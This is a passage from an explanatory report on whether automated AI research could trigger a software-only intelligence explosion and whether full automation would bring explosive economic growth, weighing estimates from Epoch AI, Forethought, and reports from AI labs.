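| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |

With returns of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 81 days, though physical limits would stop the growth at some point. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months, so there could be a year of very fast change even if the loop doesn't sustain itself.

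In the model, research needs only thinking. Suppose it also needs compute for experiments, and that experiments account for two-thirds of research effort and labor for one-third. R is then proportional to E^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where E is experimental compute and L is labor. When the chips are fixed, only L grows, so the returns fall to a third of their former value. In the table's explosive case, they drop from 3 to exactly 1, and every doubling takes the same 30 days. In the slow case, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last.

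The loop is even weaker if labor cannot replace experiments at all. The number of experiments then caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are, and progress slows as improvements become harder to find.

### What the estimates show

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes a 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Anson Ho. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. They estimated returns of 0.83, slightly below the threshold, but with a standard error of 0.15, the true value could be above it. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran, so the estimate reflects experiments at least as much as thinking.

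Their central estimates for four other fields were above 1: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Each estimate is based on a single average growth rate, and none is significantly above 1. The figure for the whole American economy is only about 0.3.

Forethought used the same estimates to argue for the loop. It raised them to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would be fixed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reduced the returns about threefold for the same reason, which put their estimate below 1. The same reduction would turn Forethought's range of 1 to 4 into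 0.3 to 1.3. Whether the loop is likely therefore depends heavily on how much experiments contribute compared with researchers, which neither side has measured well.

Forethought had several reasons for the smaller reduction. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and turn to methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

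*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests whether labor can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, chip prices, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used it to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more a company increases its compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labor and compute are good enough substitutes that a runaway loop is possible. If it is below 1, the compute available for experiments limits research effort, and growth would explode only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have caused the explosion.

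They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and about zero when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This difference bears directly on Forethought's first reply. With better algorithms, an experiment of a given size needs less compute, but developers can also build better leading models with the same compute. If useful experiments have to be near the size of the leading models, the number a company can run does not rise.

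Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they estimated research compute by assuming that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their second calculation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the podcast's speakers some support. It cites findings that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so many improvements may help only when compute grows. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because companies were building large models, and they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

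Two calculations from 2026 put the loop close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough, or automated researchers would have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, or would be spread too thinly over all the tasks. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per unit of compute, and the loop took off in 49 percent of simulations.

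That probably overstates how much automating AI research would speed up AI progress. Tadepalli left out compute for experiments and inferred the growth in AI's abilities from METR's task lengths, which Erdil considers a poor guide to real work.

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but that the effect is growing.

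Their threshold depends on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold. With the newer estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below Anthropic's figure.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code that serves models.

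A success rate that doubles in seven months weakens Erdil's claim that agency is a distant obstacle, but a task of a few hours is still far from a research program. OpenAI's percentages also measure how much work AI can do, which may grow a lot without speeding up discovery much. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), Kahn reported that by September OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each human day. If that output were as good as the staff's, the company's research labor would have quadrupled. With experiments counting for two-thirds of research effort, total effort would have risen only about 1.6-fold.

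In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Sevilla and Edelman would expect these results, but they are not decisive, because AI's help could have offset the growing difficulty of research and kept the index rising steadily.

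In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Progress could still depend on a growing supply of chips even if AI is helping in this way, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index.

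### A test that would separate the two views

All these companies were adding compute while their agents improved, so their results cannot show what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed amount of it. To find out, a developer would have to vary research labor and experimental compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, and using AI agents instead of additional staff to keep the cost down.

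An AI developer could test how much automation speeds up research by giving some teams ten times as much AI labor but no more compute for experiments. If labor substitutes easily for experiments, the teams' research effort could rise almost tenfold. If experiments count for two-thirds and labor for one-third, it would roughly double, and if labor cannot replace experiments at all, it would hardly change. The developer would need to repeat the test as its algorithms improved, to see how quickly further gains became harder to find. An easier but rougher test is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

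## Whether full automation would bring explosive economic growth

A software-only singularity could stall for lack of chips. But if AI could do every kind of work, it could also build the chips and the factories and power plants they need. The podcast's speakers therefore take seriously the possibility of explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by 30 percent a year or more, compared with about 3 percent now. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth, in 7 years at 10 percent and in 2.6 years at 30 percent. After 25 years at 30 percent, it would be 700 times larger.

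### The argument from labor

Besiroglu set out the argument in Epoch AI's January 2025 episode. An economy makes its output from labor and capital, such as machines and buildings. If it doubled both, it could run a second copy of everything it does now and double its output. Twice as many people would also have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

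At present this does not make growth explosive, because a society can spend its output on more machines but cannot buy more workers. AI that could replace a person in any job would remove that limit. Society could then buy labor in the form of chips, data centers and electricity. Spending the added output on more AI workers and machines would raise output by an even larger proportion, and growth would speed up with each round.

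Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, expressed this as an equation:

Y = A × K^a

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that money can buy, which would now include AI workers. The exponent a is 1 if doubling K doubles output, and lower if something else limits output. Growth accelerates if a and the returns to research add up to more than 1. The American economy's returns to research are low, about 0.32, but growth would still accelerate if a were above 0.68.

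Growth could reach 30 percent even without new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an AI worker would have to cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated that hardware matching a human brain's computation costs about $15,000. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

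On the podcast, Besiroglu used a simpler example. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and, by some estimates, computes about as fast as a brain. If it did the work of an American office worker, its earnings would be enough to buy another chip in about a year, so the number of AI workers could double every year. At $30,000 per worker, the formula requires a saving rate of about 32 percent.

The example leaves out the cost of electricity and buildings, and it assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If AI needed ten chips to replace one person, a year's wages would cover only a tenth of the chips' price, and the number of AI workers would take about seven years to double. Wages would also fall as the number of AI workers grew, unless other capital grew as quickly.

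A one-time gain can also produce explosive growth if it comes fast enough. Erdil estimated that automating half of all tasks could at least double output, because the people who did those tasks could move to the other half. A doubling spread over ten years adds about 7 percent a year. To reach 30 percent a year, output would have to double in 2.6 years.

### The odds

In January 2025 Erdil put the chance of explosive growth at about 50 percent, assuming AI could do all remote and physical work. He attributed this figure to the 2023 review, but the review gives even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Unless automation is certain, that implies the chance of explosive growth after automation is above 50 percent. In Epoch AI's March episode, Barnett was 70 to 80 percent sure of explosive growth, assuming AI as good as people at everything and able to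 run on about as much computation as a brain.

Most economists would find these odds far too high. Besiroglu recalled telling a development economist over dinner that 30 percent growth was plausible. The economist asked whether he meant per decade, then laughed after realizing that he did not. Erdil thought skepticism was the right first reaction, since people had made similar claims about nuclear power and the internet. He considered AI different because it could replace labor, which earns most of the world's income. He also pointed out that growth has sped up before. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people lived by foraging and about every 1,000 years after they began farming. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years.

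### GATE and the supply of investment

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the feedback between AI and the economy. One part of the model converts spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A second part uses training compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can perform, and inference compute to calculate how many digital workers are available to perform them. The last part combines these workers with people and machines to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

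GATE's users choose its assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones, so it produces many scenarios rather than one forecast. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 episode, its models often show growth much higher than 30 percent once AI can do every job. But GATE leaves out data shortages and treats manual and mental tasks alike, so it has no separate delay for building robots.

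Edelman disagreed mainly with GATE's assumption that a benevolent planner invests whatever amount will give people the most consumption over time. Investors cannot tell whether AI deserves billions of dollars or tens of trillions, and investing ten or more times too much would be ruinous, so they project current results a year or two ahead. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain and learns from events, but the planner still weighs probabilities in a way that Edelman thinks real investors do not.

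Under Edelman's rule, annual investment in AI is about ten times AI's revenue, and each tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the one before. The first takes one year, the second two and the third three, so a thousandfold expansion takes six years. Annual growth slows from tenfold to about threefold and then to about twofold.

Investors have put in at least as much money as the rule suggests. Based on the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, the rule would have allowed about $300 billion of investment. By November 2026, Nvidia's annualized sales alone were about $460 billion. AI revenue also grew in the meantime, so the rule may still be roughly right.

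Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist, raised a different objection in Epoch AI's October 2025 episode. GATE assumes that some amount of compute is enough for full automation, and estimates how many tasks AI can do along the way by drawing a curve from today's models to that point. Trammell said the curve "just seems totally made up". He would rather wait until AI has fully automated some kinds of work and extrapolate from those. Trammell has since become the institute's head of economics, according to Patel.

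He also doubted that jobs divide neatly into tasks. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI had given him the example of an email she had to send him and then discuss with him on a call. AI could write the email faster, but she would have to learn what AI had written before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A model that counts tasks would predict a large gain in her productivity, but there would be none until AI could also handle the call. Barnett had made a similar argument about jobs that need several abilities at once. The eventual gains could also be larger than the model predicts, because one AI system could remember and connect far more work than any person.

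### The growth forecasts

| Speaker | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | March 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row: median about 35 years away |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row: median 10 to 15 years away |
| Barnett | March 2025 | 30% growth: median about 20 years away, perhaps slightly more |
| Sevilla and Edelman | September 2025 | Most likely path: about 4% around 2030 and 10% by 2035 |
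| Trammell | October 2025 | Growth ten times faster within 50 years: more likely than not |

Barnett's date for 30 percent growth is later than his date for AI with the necessary abilities because he was not sure that such AI would make the economy grow that fast. Before he studied AI, Erdil would have guessed that 30 percent growth was about 200 years away.

Sevilla and Edelman's forecast starts from American growth of about 2 percent a year. One of them argued that AI companies earning several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030 would be enough to double that rate. This is doubtful, because American output is about $30 trillion a year, so it would have to grow by an extra $600 billion every year. AI revenue would have to rise by that much annually, or customers would have to gain far more from AI than they pay for it. The other speaker thought that spending on chips, factories and data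 centers might raise growth before the use of AI did.

The 10 percent forecast for 2035 is harder to reconcile with the speakers' other numbers. One of them proposed a rule of thumb that automating 1 percent of tasks in a year adds one percentage point to that year's growth. They estimated that remote tasks take up 30 percent of Americans' working time. If AI took over those tasks evenly over ten years, it would add 3 points a year, for total growth of about 5 percent. In January, Besiroglu had put the remote share at close to 50 percent, which would bring total growth to about 7 percent.

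Growth can still reach 10 percent if most of the automation comes late. Suppose AI automates 2 percent of tasks in 2030 and a larger share each year, reaching 8 percent in 2035. Growth then rises from 4 to 10 percent, as the speakers forecast, but AI will have automated the entire 30 percent by the end of 2035. From 2036 growth would fall, unless robots had started to do physical work or AI had sped up technological progress.

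The speakers expected faster science to help somewhat. One thought that a thousandfold increase in researchers could advance some fields by a decade in a year, though the average advance might be closer to three years. The other doubted this, arguing much as Erdil did that extra researchers soon add little.

### Robots

At least one of the speakers thought the economy would need robots to grow by well over 10 percent. They imagined production starting in earnest around 2035 and reaching hundreds of millions or even billions of robots by 2038. One estimated that a humanoid robot now costs $100,000 to $1 million and works less well than a person. At the lower price, $100 billion would buy a million robots and $10 trillion would buy 100 million.

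To show how hard it is to expand manufacturing, one speaker said the world makes about 100,000 cars a year. The true figure for motor vehicles is around 90 million, so making 100,000 robots a year would be a small industry, and the first stage of the expansion would be easier than the comparison suggested.

The later stages remain very hard. To have 300 million robots after three years, manufacturers would need to make an average of 100 million a year, more than the vehicle industry's current annual output. Three billion robots would require more than ten times that industry's output and, at $100,000 each, would cost over four times what the world pays in wages each year. Robots could help build other robots, and better designs could lower the price, but the 2038 date leaves little time for either. One speaker said the forecast "goes bananas" after 2040, and the speakers declined to forecast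 beyond that year.

### What could hold growth back

In March 2025, Erdil quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu as predicting that AI would raise output by only 0.5 or 0.6 percent in total over ten years. Erdil's median forecast was that output in 2030 would be about 5 percent higher than without AI, which is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure per year. He thought Acemoglu's main mistake was to assume that AI in ten years would be only slightly better than it is today. Ten years earlier, the same method would have predicted better image labeling and missed language models. This is a strong objection to Acemoglu's figure, but it does not show that growth will be explosive. An extra 5 percent by 2030 is about one percentage point a year, similar to what Barnett thought information technology had added in the 1990s.

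Land, energy and minerals are more serious obstacles to explosive growth, because their supply is harder to increase than that of chips. Erdil called this the decisive objection but thought the limits were still many orders of magnitude away. Growth economists had told him that the economy could plausibly keep growing at its current rate for another 200 years. At 3 percent a year, that would make it about 370 times larger. At 30 percent, it would reach the same size in 23 years, so if there are enough resources for the first case, there are enough for the second. But people might not be able to open mines, build power stations and find substitutes for scarce materials nearly ten times as fast.

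Scarcity also affects who would benefit. Economists often argue that people will always have work because they will always be relatively better than machines at something. Erdil replied that relative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI worker used as much energy as a person and did ten times the work, nobody would pay a person more than a tenth of what that energy costs. Income would go to the owners of land, natural resources and capital. Humanity as a whole could still become much richer, because people own all of these today, but anyone with only labor to sell would not.

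Regulation could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted this but thought that holding AI back for long would require governments to keep cooperating when each would be tempted to defect. In Epoch AI's December 2025 episode, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former member of the European Parliament, described obstacles that could arise without such cooperation. However many new drugs AI proposes, regulators still have to approve them and doctors have to learn to use them. Lawyers could persuade legislators to ban house sales without a lawyer's signature. He thought people in Silicon Valley underestimated these delays because they mostly see AI at work in programming, its best application.

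Garicano still considered a burst of much faster growth possible, perhaps for five or ten years. He expected little change while people have to check AI's work, because the time they have limits how much AI can do. Once AI can work unsupervised in a profession, that profession's output could jump. He also discussed this threshold in a July 2026 talk about his book *Messy Jobs*, which Markus' Academy summarizes in *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

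If AI never crosses that threshold, it could even damage growth. Junior lawyers and consultants do routine work for their seniors in exchange for training. AI now does much of that work, so firms have less reason to hire and train them. Garicano cited a study of about 62 million workers that found junior employment was falling in occupations exposed to AI while senior employment grew. In ten or fifteen years, there might be too few experts to supervise the AI.

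Trammell thought the standard growth model overstated how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel. In the model, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. On a real assembly line, engineers could achieve only so much in five minutes, however many there were. But he added that AI might ease this limit, because a single large AI system could coordinate work that people now have to divide among themselves. He judged that such obstacles and the pressure of international competition roughly canceled out, so he gave even odds that growth would be much more than ten times today's rate.

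### How to tell whether it has begun

Growth statistics might not show the start of such a change. Garicano imagined AI providing legal and medical services for free. Patients and clients would be much better off, but the value of those services would drop out of GDP, and some lawyers and doctors might be unemployed for years. Trammell described a similar effect that could last even after full automation. As goods become abundant, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so measured growth depends mostly on newer goods that are still scarce. If those goods were slow to produce, GDP might grow slowly while the world changed enormously.

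Trammell therefore looked at other signs, using a method from the economist William Nordhaus. If AI were replacing labor across the economy, a growing share of income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell updated Nordhaus's figures and found no such trend by October 2025. He also traced what people pay for particular goods back through their supply chains to see how the money is split between workers and owners. For semiconductors, the split had always been about half and half.

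These results are weak evidence against a coming acceleration, because detailed semiconductor figures appear only every five years and, if AI first improved its own software, the effects would reach the wider economy late. Economic growth was also ordinary when the speakers made their forecasts. In March 2025 Erdil estimated US growth at 2 to 2.5 percent a year, less than half the rate in his and Barnett's first milestone.
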